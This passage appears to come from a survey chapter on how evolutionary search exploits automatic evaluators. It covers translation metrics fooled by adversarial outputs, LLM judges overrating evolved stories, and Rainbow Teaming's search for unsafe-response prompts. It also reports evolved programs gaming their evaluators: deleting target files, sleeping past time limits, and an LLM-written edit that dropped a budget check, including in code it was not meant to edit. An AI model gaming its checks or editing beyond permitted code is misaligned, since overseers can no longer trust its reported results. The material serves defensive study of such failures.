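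Summing BLEU and the two COMET scores gave the best UniTE score, but it isn't clear that evolution improved on choosing among the original 40 candidates. UniTE rose from 0.369 to 0.395, while BLEURT fell from 0.726 to 0.717. Compared with the best of the 40, UniTE rose for 43% of sentences and fell for 35%. The sample was also small, because the slowest fitness function took five days to process 150 sentences on one graphics card.

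Jon and Bojar also ran the search with the true reference. With ChrF as the fitness function, the search reached a ChrF of 87.1 out of 100, compared with 65.4 for the best of the original 40, while UniTE fell to −0.08. The reference, a good translation, would have scored 100, but the search collected fragments of it and filled the gaps with poor text. Optimizing a metric can therefore produce poor text even if the metric's highest-scoring output is correct.

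With COMET and the true reference, the UniTE score rose to 0.588, compared with 0.477 for the best of the 40. Some of this gain probably came from access to the reference, since UniTE also scored the output against it.

#### Why a mixture can help

Combining metrics helps when a change that inflates one score lowers another. For instance, adding a rare, irrelevant adjective may raise the reference-free COMET score, but it also breaks up word sequences that count towards BLEU. Combining metrics gives no protection against a change that inflates all of them.

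When metrics are summed, a large undeserved gain on one can also outweigh losses on the others, and the metric whose scores vary most has the most influence. Jon and Bojar added the scores without exploring how to scale them. A designer could divide each metric by its standard deviation among the original translations, so that none dominates just because of its units, and reject any candidate that falls too far on a single metric.

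In *CUNI at WMT23 General Translation Task*, Jon, Popel and Bojar (2023) tried different weights and newer versions of COMET. The table shows results on 150 sentences from a 2022 test set, with COMET's reference-based and reference-free versions weighted equally.

| Fitness function | BLEU | BLEURT | UniTE | New translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 0.785 | 0.540 | 0% |
| The two 2020 COMETs | 36.4 | 0.771 | 0.574 | 77% |
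| The two 2022 COMETs | 43.6 | 0.800 | 0.612 | 46% |

The 2022 versions gave better results on all three held-out metrics. Jon and colleagues suggest that developers had designed these versions to handle invented content and unexpected words better. Adding BLEU and ChrF to the fitness function no longer helped much with the 2022 versions, so combining metrics may matter less when the main metric is harder to exploit.

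They entered the method in a 2023 translation competition, with a fitness function that combined the 2022 COMETs, BLEU and ChrF. Going from English to Czech, the evolved entry beat the two systems that supplied its starting translations on all three metrics. Human judgement is better evidence, because the method had optimised for those metrics. Jon (2024), in *Thesis proposal*, reports that human evaluators scored the evolved translations slightly higher in both language pairs, but that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

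### Looking for translations that fool the metric

The same algorithm can search for a metric's weaknesses. In a second experiment, Jon and Bojar let mutation use any word from the English list and gave the true reference to the metrics that could use one. They counted a result as adversarial if its score on the chosen metric rose and its UniTE score fell, each by more than 0.001, compared with the original translations.

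| Metric in the fitness function | Chosen metric rose | Chosen metric rose and UniTE fell |
|---|---|---|
| COMET with a reference | 128 of 150 (85%) | 57 of 150 (38%) |
| COMET without a reference | 148 of 150 (99%) | 142 of 150 (95%) |
| BLEU | 150 of 150 (100%) | 113 of 150 (75%) |

The 0.001 threshold also counts very small declines, but some of the errors were severe. For a Czech sentence saying that a chef killed a model, the system's translation, "Model was killed by chef", scored 0.28 on the reference-free COMET, while "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier" scored 0.64. The UniTE score fell from 0.70 to −1.22. The reference-free COMET tended to give higher scores to translations with unusual words, added adjectives and names, and missing punctuation. Jon and Bojar suspect that it prefers longer or more specific text.

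The errors that COMET missed when given a reference were usually smaller and harder to notice. Another Czech sentence says that Martin Ráž went cycling in Moravia with friends. The system had already mistranslated the region as "Moray", and the search replaced it with "Christiania". The COMET score rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while the UniTE score fell from 0.58 to 0.07. A reader who doesn't know Czech would have no reason to suspect the new translation.

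According to Jon and Bojar, earlier work found that the two kinds of COMET agreed about equally well with human ratings of well-formed translations. The reference probably matters more here because it provides correct English wording to compare with the output. Without it, the metric can only check an odd English word against the Czech source. A designer who has reference translations should therefore use them in the fitness function, even if a reference-free metric performs equally well on ordinary output.

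In a third experiment, Jon and Bojar asked ChatGPT for 40 versions of a message telling readers to invest in a fictitious company and send money to its bank account. They used these as the starting population for each of the 150 sentences. For 13 sentences, the search produced a version of the message that the reference-free COMET rated above the system's real translation. For one of these, which means "It is intimate", the system's translation scored −0.07 and the investment message scored 0.40. This would be dangerous in a service that uses such a metric to decide which translations can skip human checking.

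#### Rewarding disagreement

In their first study, Jon and Bojar ran the search and only then used UniTE to see which results were bad. Jon describes how their 2024 follow-up put the held-out metric into the fitness function with a small negative weight. With O for the metric under test, H for the other metric and w for the weight,

F = O − wH

The search then favours translations on which the two metrics disagree. The weight needs to be small because a large one lets the search gain fitness by ruining a translation, even when O correctly penalises the damage. Suppose a change lowers O by 0.1 and H by 1. With w = 0.05, fitness falls by 0.05 and selection works against the change. With w = 0.5, fitness rises by 0.4, although the change has revealed no weakness in O.

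This search again found that learned metrics were insensitive to changed names, and that BLEURT overwhelmingly gave higher scores to strings that aren't English words, which were in the word list by mistake. Once H is part of the fitness function, it is no longer independent evidence that a translation is bad. H may also give a good translation a low score, so someone still has to read the results or check them with a third metric.

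### Metrics that penalise too much

A metric can also underrate good text. In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) searched for small changes that lowered a translation's score by more than they should. They used 19,000 outputs from German-to-English systems from 2012, 2017 and 2022, and rescaled each metric's scores to a standard deviation of 1.

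A change counted as a success if it lowered the score by more than one standard deviation and raised the text's perplexity by no more than 10. Perplexity, used here to measure naturalness, is higher for text to which a language model assigns a lower probability. One of the four methods was a genetic algorithm that replaced words with others of similar meaning, with a population of 30 and up to 15 generations. The table gives the range of success rates across the three years for this method and for one that only deletes words.

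| Metric | Genetic search | Deleting words |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 71–76% | 38–44% |
| BLEURT | 75–80% | 31–34% |
| COMET | about 12% | 50–53% |

Huang and Baldwin don't explain why COMET's rate was so much lower under genetic search. One possible reason is that COMET also takes the source sentence as input, which stays the same when a word in the translation changes. COMET's scores on the original outputs may also have been more spread out, which would make one standard deviation a larger drop for COMET than for the other metrics.

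A low rate here doesn't mean that COMET is safe to optimise. If a metric's score barely changes when a word changes, it will rarely drop by a full standard deviation, but a search can also insert wrong words with little loss of score. Both studies used the same 2020 version of COMET, and in Jon and Bojar's experiment it gave a higher score when "Moray" was changed to "Christiania". The word-deletion results also show that COMET's scores weren't generally harder to change.

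A large drop in a metric's score can be correct if the change damaged the translation, so Huang and Baldwin collected human ratings for 2,800 pairs of original and altered translations. The metric's score dropped significantly more than the human rating in 25 of the 36 combinations of metric, year and method. In one example, replacing "pot" with "casserole" lowered the COMET score by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by less than one.

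An excessive penalty makes selection discard good candidates whose wording differs from the reference, but unlike an inflated score, it doesn't give the search a shortcut. Using several reference translations would reduce this problem, because a legitimate synonym is more likely to appear in at least one of them.

### Whether newer metrics have the same weaknesses

Newer learned metrics are better in some respects but still miss important errors. *REBEAL* (2026) reports a test in which human translations were deliberately damaged in seven ways. On average, xCOMET-XXL scored the damaged version higher than the clean one 8% of the time, compared with 7% for MetricX-24-XXL and 15% for ChrF and BERTScore.

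When the damage consisted of replacing names, however, the rates were 27% for xCOMET-XXL and 23% for MetricX-24-XXL, the lowest of any metric in the test that used a reference. Both metrics also rated text in the wrong language as better more than 10% of the time, an error that simple overlap metrics detect easily. A fitness function could therefore include a separate language check.

These figures probably understate the risk in a search, because it can try many changes and keep the one that works. If each swapped name had an independent 25% chance of raising the score, ten attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Real attempts on the same sentence aren't independent, so the real figure would differ, but more attempts can only increase the chance of finding an error.

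Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, used a test set that includes empty translations, unrelated text and copies of the source. They report that existing metrics can fail on unusual input such as copied source text, so a designer who uses a learned metric may still need to penalize copying.

*When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) reports that on social media posts, xCOMET scored 29% of validation samples above 0.7 although human annotators rated them 1 or lower, on a scale where translations without errors averaged 2.3. Some metrics gave higher scores to translations with more severe errors. The paper attributes this to literal translation, which keeps the words of a slang expression but loses its meaning. A metric that works on news articles may therefore fail on informal text even before an evolutionary search begins.

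None of these three studies repeated Jon and Bojar's search on the newer metrics. They show that the weaknesses persist, particularly with names, but not how quickly an evolutionary search would exploit them.

### Metrics that fail together

A held-out metric is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the one in the fitness function. Suppose the fitness score is F = Q + E and the held-out score is H = Q + E′, where Q is true quality and the errors E and E′ have the same variance and a correlation of ρ. If everything is normally distributed and quality is independent of the errors, the expected held-out score of a candidate with fitness f is

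E[H | F = f] = f · (var(Q) + ρ var(E))/(var(Q) + var(E))

If quality and error have equal variances, half of the gain in fitness is real, and a held-out metric with unrelated errors shows half of the gain. If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the held-out metric shows 90% of the gain, and the designer will think nearly all the improvement is genuine.

Combining metrics also helps less when their errors are correlated. If each of four metrics has an error variance equal to the variance of quality, then 50% of a gain in any one metric's score reflects better quality. Averaging all four raises that share to 80% if their errors are independent, but only to 54% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8.

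Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured this problem in translation and called it metric interference. For each English sentence, they generated 20 Chinese translations and used one metric to pick the best by minimum Bayes risk decoding. They then scored the chosen translations with several metrics.

| How they chose the translation | COMET | xCOMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
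|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the most probable token at each step | 87.2 | 87.3 | 72.9 | 44.5 |
| Best by COMET | 88.4 | 88.0 | 72.6 | 40.2 |
| Best by BLEURT | 87.1 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 39.1 |

Each metric gave higher scores to the translations it had helped to choose. A lower BLEU score doesn't prove that these translations were worse, since people often prefer translations selected this way. But COMET rose by more than the translations improved. Among translations whose ChrF score didn't change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. Choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to ChrF, though by less. COMET and human scores of Chinese translations diverged in a similar way.

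Pombal and colleagues attribute the shared bias to the similar training data and architectures of most learned translation metrics. One metric can therefore be a poor check on another. In the table, COMET and BLEURT disagreed about whether the translations had improved, but all the learned metrics agreed in the three other language directions tested. That agreement is weak evidence because the metrics may have learned the same mistakes from the same human ratings.

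A designer can reduce the overlap by holding out a metric that works differently and comes from another team, and by having people rate a sample. For example, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one reference-free metric only for selection, then evaluated the results with five others, including BLEU, and with human ratings for English to Japanese. One of the five, xCOMET, belongs to the same family as the selection metric, so its scores should count for less than the others'.

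A held-out metric can reveal that a system has improved only on the metric it was optimised for, provided the two metrics differ enough. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning to rewrite texts so that translation systems handle them badly. One model learned to write texts that scored very low on Sentinel, an automatic metric of how well a text will translate, but translations of those texts scored slightly higher on COMET than translations of the originals. Optimising for a specific metric could also make the writing repetitive. The word pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times in one set of texts, while the most common pair in two other sets appeared about 30 times.

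Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. Their method, MintAdjust, learns how the selecting metric's score relates to those of several other metrics, using translations that the selecting metric did not influence. It then predicts the score that a selected translation should have received. On most language pairs in a 2024 competition, the corrected scores ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics did. The method needs no human ratings, but it can't remove an error that all the other metrics share.

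### Searching a metric for weaknesses before use

A metric's accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to how it will behave when a search optimises for it. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with gradient-based reinforcement learning in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trained a classifier on a million labelled examples to recognise valid Sudoku grids written as text. They deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, and made these the only grids in the data that ended in 7.

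Pang and colleagues tested a classifier that judges whether number grids are valid. It was right on 99.3% of test examples, but it accepted all 1,000 of the invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried. When they used it as the reward for a model that completes grids, about 85% of the model's outputs ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right. They saw a similar effect in translation, where a learned reward gave an ellipsis a nearly perfect score and more than three-quarters of the outputs ended up containing one.

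A trial search can find such errors before the designer relies on the metric. The designer takes a few dozen texts, lets mutation use a wide vocabulary, evolves the texts against the metric alone, and reads the winners. Jon and Bojar defend this kind of search as a complement to hand-made tests, which only cover errors that someone has thought of. Hand-made tests are still useful for known errors. For example, learned metrics often miss changed names, and a designer who knows this can test for it directly with almost no effort.

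If the trial reveals a weakness, the designer can add a metric that penalises it, or a specific check such as comparing names and numbers with the source, and then repeat the search. Jon and Bojar, as well as Huang and Baldwin, suggest training more robust metrics on the examples they found, but neither study tested this.

The trial should also examine at least as many candidates for each text as the real search will, even if the designer can test only a few texts. Jon and Bojar's settings amount to about 600,000 candidates per sentence, counting repeats. If a shortcut appears on average once in 100,000 random candidates, a trial of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of finding it, while a full run of 600,000 almost certainly will.

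## Using a language model as the judge

A search for good stories has no reference text to compare candidates with, and no formula measures whether a story is worth reading. The designer can instead have a language model assess each candidate. This allows evolutionary search to be used for many kinds of writing, but the search may select text that the model rates too highly.

### Turning an answer into a score

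The designer might ask the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is a high-quality story about a spy, and compute a score from the probabilities it assigns to each answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Such a score can separate nearly equal candidates, but it measures the model's confidence in an answer, not the quality of the text. "Yes" is 199 times as probable as "no" for a story that scores 0.995 and 1,999 times as probable for one that scores 0.9995, but a reader might not notice any difference between the two stories.

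Ratings from 1 to 10 are easier for people to interpret, but many candidates get the same rating. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two language models assessed written descriptions of simulated landings. The stronger model gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so about half of the pairs compared by score were ties. Tied ratings give no basis for selecting one candidate over another, and once a candidate has a 10, no later candidate can score higher.

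The designer can also show the model two texts and ask which is better. This produces no score, but MAP-Elites doesn't need one, because a new candidate only has to beat the text already in its cell.

### Evolving stories and opinions

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used MAP-Elites to evolve opinion pieces about eating vegetables and stories about a spy and a politician. The opinion archive had 20 cells, running from negative to positive. The story archives ran from horror to romance, from tragic to happy endings, or across both scales in a grid of 100 cells.

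The search put a few existing texts into a prompt and had a language model with 13 billion parameters write a similar one. A second model then answered a yes-or-no question about the new text's quality and a question about a trait, such as whether its sentiment was positive or negative. The probabilities of these answers determined the text's quality score and its cell. Bradley and colleagues made the cells narrower towards the ends of each scale, because equal steps in probability didn't correspond to equal changes in the writing.

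They ran each method five times for 2,000 iterations and added up the best quality score in every cell. The search's total was significantly higher than those of four simpler methods. But the scores came from the same model that had guided the search, so they also had people judge the results.

Six people from the research team and its colleagues read five texts from each of 28 experiments without knowing which method had produced them. Two of them rated each text from 1 to 5 and assigned it a category, giving 280 sets of answers. The two raters differed by 0.9 points on average and chose the same category 73% of the time. The model also matched a rater's category 73% of the time, so it sorted texts about as reliably as another person did.

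Human ratings of quality also rose with the model's score over most of its range, but the two were no longer correlated among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the search finds phrases that make "yes" more probable without improving the text for a reader. MAP-Elites makes this worse because it replaces a text that scores 0.995 with one that scores 0.9995, even when the difference means little. A designer could treat all scores above some limit as equal, though Bradley and colleagues didn't test this.

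The table shows the human results, averaged over opinions and the two simpler story tasks. The last column, which has a maximum of 1, combines quality with the variety of categories the raters recognised.

| Method | Human rating of quality (1–5) | Human score for quality and variety |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt every time, no search | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Same examples in shuffled order, no search | 3.50 | 0.696 |
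| Random search | 3.30 | 0.606 |
| Search for quality only | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Quality-diversity search | 3.90 | 0.772 |

Quality-diversity search was clearly ahead in the model's scores, but the human raters found it about level with repeating one prompt. They gave the texts from that prompt the highest ratings for quality, possibly because it contained three handwritten examples and the model sometimes copied whole passages from them. Each row covers only 15 texts, so small differences mean little, but the advantage over plain sampling was still much weaker in the human ratings than in the model's scores.

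### Which searches the judge overrated

Some versions of the search produced far worse writing than their scores indicated. The largest difference came from the starting texts. Bradley and colleagues began some runs with the three handwritten examples and others with texts that a model had written from instructions alone. They also tried a slower form of mutation that replaced the examples in the prompt one at a time instead of all at once.

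| Starting texts | Examples replaced at each step | Human rating of quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | All | 3.90 |
| Handwritten | One | 3.80 |
| Written by a model | All | 2.23 |
| Written by a model | One | 2.80 |

With the faster mutation, the difference between the judge's total scores for the two kinds of starting text could have been chance, but the human ratings differed by 1.67 points. Opinion pieces from runs without handwritten examples repeated phrases like "Here is a random opinion piece", and some stories had misplaced titles. A person would reject these texts at once, but the judge gave them high scores. Handwritten examples probably helped by keeping the search near ordinary prose, where the judge was more reliable.

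The slower mutation didn't help consistently. Without handwritten examples, it produced the best-rated opinions of the four versions (4.3) but very poor stories on the horror-to-romance scale (1.5). Each figure comes from five texts.

Bradley and colleagues also tried a judge that needed less computation, which scored each text by how similar its numerical representation was to that of a short description. The top-scoring opinions closely resembled the description, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The language model was an imperfect judge but a better one than text similarity. People rated the opinions from its runs between 1.7 and 4.3, compared with 1.3 to 2.3 for the matching runs with the similarity judge.

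The judge's total can also fail to reflect an improvement. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the stories instead of the 13-billion one, human ratings rose from 3.43 to 4.03, but the total fell. The total depends partly on how many cells the search fills, so it doesn't measure quality alone.

### What the judge should see

A candidate's description of itself can mislead the judge. The clearest case comes from ACES, the evolutionary generator of Python puzzles described in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023). ACES prompts one language model to write a puzzle that requires a particular combination of skills, such as recursion and geometry. Another model labels the puzzle with the skills it seems to need, chosen from a list of 20, and these labels determine its cell in the archive.

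Dharna and colleagues report that when the archive started with only three puzzles, the generator began its code with a comment saying that the puzzle required, for example, tree traversal, although the code was simple and had nothing to do with trees. The labelling model repeated the claim. Most of the archive filled up, so the system falsely appeared to be producing a great variety of puzzles.

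The generator could do this without any intention to deceive. Its instructions named the skills, so it was likely to list them in a comment. The archive then rewarded the comment, because a puzzle with a rare combination of labels often lands in an empty cell, where it has no competitor. Pourcel and colleagues add that the system used such puzzles unusually often as examples for new ones, which spread the misleading descriptions further.

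According to Dharna and colleagues, the remedy was to show the labeller only the code, without the generator's comments. The published system also keeps the generator's claims from the labeller, but in a slightly different way. A model that hasn't seen the requested skills writes a new description of the puzzle, and the labeller reads that description along with the puzzle and a solution.

Pourcel and colleagues say that this reduces the problem, but they don't give rates from before and after the change, so the evidence for the remedy is one team's report. When they checked the final system on 60 puzzles they had labelled by hand, 71% of the model's labels were correct, and it found 75% of the labels they had assigned. They also measured variety using numerical representations of the puzzles from two other models, neither of which had guided ACES. The puzzles from ACES were still more varied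 than those from simpler methods, so the variety wasn't just a product of false labels.

Code can still contain hints after its comments are removed. The labeller sometimes labelled a puzzle a set problem just because it used Python's `set` function, so an unnecessary call to that function might be enough to get that label. A designer could also delete unused code and replace descriptive variable names before labelling. For a story or an essay, the equivalent is to remove any preface or note about how well the text meets the instructions.

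ACES measures a puzzle's difficulty by having a language model attempt it 50 times, rather than by asking a judge to rate it. The puzzle's fitness is the percentage of attempts that fail, and unsolved puzzles are discarded. Pourcel and colleagues argue that this is harder to exploit than a judge's rating, but they describe one possible exploit, which they never observed. A puzzle could ignore the answer and accept at random one time in 50. On average, 98% of attempts at such a puzzle would fail, and about 64% of such puzzles would be solved at least once and therefore kept.

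#### Earlier drafts and scores

Whether the judge sees earlier drafts can also matter. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a language model revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model, with different instructions, scored each draft from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. The process had no population or selection, so it wasn't evolution, but the model still revised the essays to raise the judge's score.

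The researchers recruited 23 people with a background in the humanities, and three of them rated each draft. When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one draft at a time and none of the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. Grammar and punctuation were an exception, as people agreed that these kept improving.

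Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see. The judge's scores clearly exceeded the human ratings when both saw the same number of rounds, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the numbers differed. A designer can easily apply this result by starting a new conversation for every judgement and leaving out earlier drafts and scores. The effect may be smaller with newer models, since human raters found that GPT-4's later drafts did improve, although its scores were also too high.

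### Comparing candidates instead of scoring them

The best-known case for comparison is Rainbow Teaming, which searched for prompts that draw unsafe responses from a target model and at first scored them with a classifier. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of its researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that mutation produced prompts unlike anything the target model or the classifier had been trained on. The classifier began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't draw unsafe responses.

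The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compares candidates, which Samvelyan says was more resilient. In *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), the judge compares the target's responses to the new prompt and to the one already in the cell, then picks the more effective prompt. It repeats the comparison several times with the order swapped, and the majority result is final.

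Swapping the order matters because some models tend to choose whichever text comes first. With swapping, a judge that always did so would give each candidate half the votes, and the designer could then keep the old one. Repeated votes also reduce random mistakes. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of five votes is right about 84% of the time. Voting doesn't help with an error that the judge makes every time.

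Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for preferring comparisons to grades. Earlier research had found that language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare two answers than when they grade one, and a comparison has no maximum score at which progress stops. They report that a separate test of the comparison judge supported both claims. Their account alone doesn't establish that comparisons are better, because they changed the kind of model as well as the question it was given.

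*Ordinal Credit Assignment* reports independent measurements in which both judges were more accurate when comparing descriptions than when scoring them, with a larger advantage for the stronger judge. When that judge ranked the descriptions instead of scoring them, only 2.7% of pairs were ties. But the descriptions didn't come from a search optimizing for the judge's approval, so these results show that comparisons are more accurate on ordinary candidates, but not whether they resist exploitation.

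*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), however, reports a small reinforcement-learning experiment, described by the researchers as preliminary, in which reward hacking appeared sooner with comparisons than in the baseline. A judge chose between two solutions to a problem, and the model being trained received a reward of 1 for the chosen solution and 0 for the other. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to accept a wrong one. But the judge was choosing solutions for reasons other than correctness, and comparisons trained the model more efficiently towards those choices.

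These results are compatible because comparisons solve problems with the scale, such as ties and a maximum that many candidates reach, but don't change what the judge responds to. If the judge always chooses the longer of two stories, the stories will keep getting longer, with no maximum score to stop them. A judge's choices can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the candidate in a cell might keep being replaced without any improvement.

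The wording of the question can also make comparisons unreliable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) asked language models which of two stories was more creative. Every model trained further after its initial training on text failed a basic competence check that the two original models passed. On scrambled text, some of them defaulted to the same answer position. A designer can test for this before the search by pairing good stories with scrambled copies and showing each pair in both orders.

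### Using several judges

Bradley and colleagues suggest scoring texts with several models, in the hope that their weaknesses won't coincide, but they didn't try it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the idea in reinforcement learning, where judges scored a model's answers against a fixed list of criteria. Results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, varied by about 4.3 percentage points depending on which of five judges was used in training. Combining judges helped when they complemented each other, and the paper attributes the gain to this rather than to averaging out their mistakes.

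That is evidence for choosing judges with different strengths, though it comes from training a model's weights and not from evolving text. As with learned translation metrics, using several judges offers little protection if they share errors. One error they may share is a preference for machine-written text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated stories without being told who or what had written them. The model's ratings favoured machine-written stories and differed significantly from the human ratings on all 11 aspects of creativity.

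A bias that raised every candidate's score equally would not affect selection. But when an archive starts with handwritten texts, a bias toward machine-written text may let candidates replace them without being better. The search would then lose the examples that seem to have kept Bradley and colleagues' runs close to ordinary prose. The designer can avoid this by keeping the handwritten texts permanently available as examples, whatever their scores.

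Using a judge from a different model family than the writer may also help. *LLM Review* (2026), a study of stories that language models revise after feedback, found that GPT-4o's stories got the highest ratings from a judge in the same family but did less well on measures of novelty that didn't use a judge. The paper treats this as possible but unproven self-preference, since GPT-4o's stories may be better despite being less novel.

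Recent studies like these mostly test judges on text that no evolutionary search has optimised to score well with them. Bradley and colleagues' 2023 experiment therefore still seems to be the most direct evidence of how people rate stories evolved for a language-model judge. Models are now much better, and the range in which scores stop tracking human opinion may well have moved.

### Changing the judge during the search

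When people find that a judge overrates something, the designer can add a warning to its instructions, train it on human ratings of the latest winners, or replace it. In principle, doing this regularly would stop a search from exploiting the same weakness for long. But researchers did not test regular updates in any of the three evolutionary systems described here, and the Rainbow Teaming researchers replaced their evaluator as a redesign, not as a routine step within a run.

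The nearest evidence is again from reinforcement learning. *Judging the Judges* describes earlier work in which revising the judge's criteria during training made the reward less variable. A less variable reward isn't necessarily more accurate, however. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a judge and the model it trains can adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared weaknesses. This could happen in an evolutionary search if the designer updated the judge using its own verdicts on the archive, since a text that it wrongly rated highly would become an example of good writing. Fresh human ratings would avoid that problem, but only for the kinds of text that people were shown.

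Changing the judge also makes old scores misleading. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, found that stronger judges generally gave lower scores than weaker ones, and it warns against mixing their scores in one ranking. However, capable judges mostly agreed on which systems were strong or weak.

If the designer replaced the judge partway through a run, the archive would mix scores from the two judges. Suppose the old judge gave a repetitive story 0.998 and the new one would give it 0.3. A good story that gets 0.9 from the new judge can't replace the repetitive one while the old score stands, so the designer has to rescore the whole archive after every change of judge. If the judge compares texts instead of scoring them, there are no old scores to update, but a bad text still stays in its cell until the judge compares it with a new candidate, and the search can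 use it as an example in the meantime.

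## Keeping evolved programs away from their own evaluator

Unlike a story, an evolved program runs, usually on the same machine as its evaluator and sometimes in the same process, with shared memory. The program may be able to raise its score without improving its answers by altering the files, data or measurements that the score depends on. A better metric or set of examples won't prevent this.

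Most recorded cases come from tasks other than writing text, such as repairing software or speeding up calculations. They matter for language tasks whenever the search evolves a program, such as a text extractor or an agent's scaffold.

### Deleted answers and sleeping programs

*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that GenProg worked on old programs written in C. A C program normally has the same permissions as the user who started it, including permission to delete files. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments in which the fitness function compared each candidate's output with target output in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the experimenters had written the test function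 in a way that gave that candidate and all its peers perfect scores when the files were missing.

Ordinary code could have this effect. Suppose the evaluator loops over the target's lines and adds one to an error count whenever the candidate's line differs. If the target has no lines, the loop never runs and the error count stays at zero, the best possible result.

A candidate that uses this shortcut can ruin a search by running once, even if it leaves no offspring. Once the files are gone, every candidate gets a perfect score, so selection picks parents at random and no longer removes harmful mutations, which then accumulate.

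GenProg's sleeping programs came from another project, in which the experimenters limited each candidate's processor time to stop it from running indefinitely. A sleeping program uses almost no processor time, so it can run indefinitely without reaching the limit. Lehman and colleagues say that the experimenters eventually overcame these problems, along with the sorting program that returned an empty list, by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

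### A policy that kept the whole cache

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in much more detail and includes the code. The candidate programs selected what a language model could discard from its working memory, and the fitness function measured how well the model then answered questions about a long text.

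When a language model reads a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. It stores them in a key–value (KV) cache so that it can reuse them when processing later tokens instead of recomputing them. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. In an example from Poudel and colleagues, the cache for 8,192 tokens takes up about 4 gigabytes, and discarding three-quarters of it saves about 3.

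An eviction policy chooses which tokens' keys and values to discard. If the text has L tokens and the policy must discard a fraction r of them, the number it may keep is

k = L(1 − r), rounded down

For a text of 4,096 tokens with r = 0.88, k is 491.

Each candidate program had one function that scored every token's importance and another that returned the positions of the tokens to keep. The evaluator discarded the other tokens and tested the model on RULER, a benchmark of long texts whose tasks include finding planted facts. OpenEvolve ran the search, and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the edits.

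The RULER score measures only answer quality. Keeping more tokens generally improves the answers, so the fitness function favoured policies that exceeded their budget, and only a separate check could enforce the limit.

#### Five missing characters

The original code selected the tokens like this:

`np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

Suppose six tokens, in positions 0 to 5, have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, and the budget is two. The first part of the code rearranges the positions so that the two with the highest scores come last, for example 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 0. The final part, `[-k:]`, takes the last two, 3 and 0.

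In two of four runs, the language model deleted `[-k:]`, so the function returned every position. The evaluator didn't count the positions it received and kept the token at each one, so the policies discarded nothing. They scored 95.6 out of 100 on the full benchmark, compared with 95.7 for the model with its whole cache.

Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because the two scores were so close, and found the fault by inspecting which tokens the policies kept. They then added a length check to the evaluator, restored the missing code in both policies and tested them again. The table compares the results with those of other policies. Every row except the first shows results with 88% of the cache discarded.

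| Policy | RULER score |
|---|---|
| No compression | 95.7 |
| FRC, the best policy from the wider project | 84.6 |
| AdaSnapKV, designed by hand | 70.6 |
| ChunkKV, designed by hand | 69.2 |
| First faulty policy, corrected | 68.2 |
| Second faulty policy, corrected | 27.0 |

The two faulty policies had looked equally good, but they differed by 41 points once they had to discard tokens. When a policy keeps every token, its importance scores don't affect the result, so selection no longer favours policies that score importance well.

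A smaller breach of the budget would have been harder to notice. When Poudel and colleagues raised FRC's token budget from 12% to 25%, its score rose by more than nine points to 94.0. A policy that kept twice its allowed tokens might therefore have looked like an impressive discovery without coming suspiciously close to the uncompressed score.

#### The same edit in locked code

In a later run of 1,500 iterations, which took about three weeks, the function that selected the tokens was outside the part of the program that the language model was supposed to edit. OpenEvolve marks the editable part with comments at its beginning and end. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 on the larger of the search's two test samples while discarding 83% of the cache. At iteration 1,264, a new best program scored 95.6, but the `[-k:]` was missing again, this time from the function outside the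 editable part.

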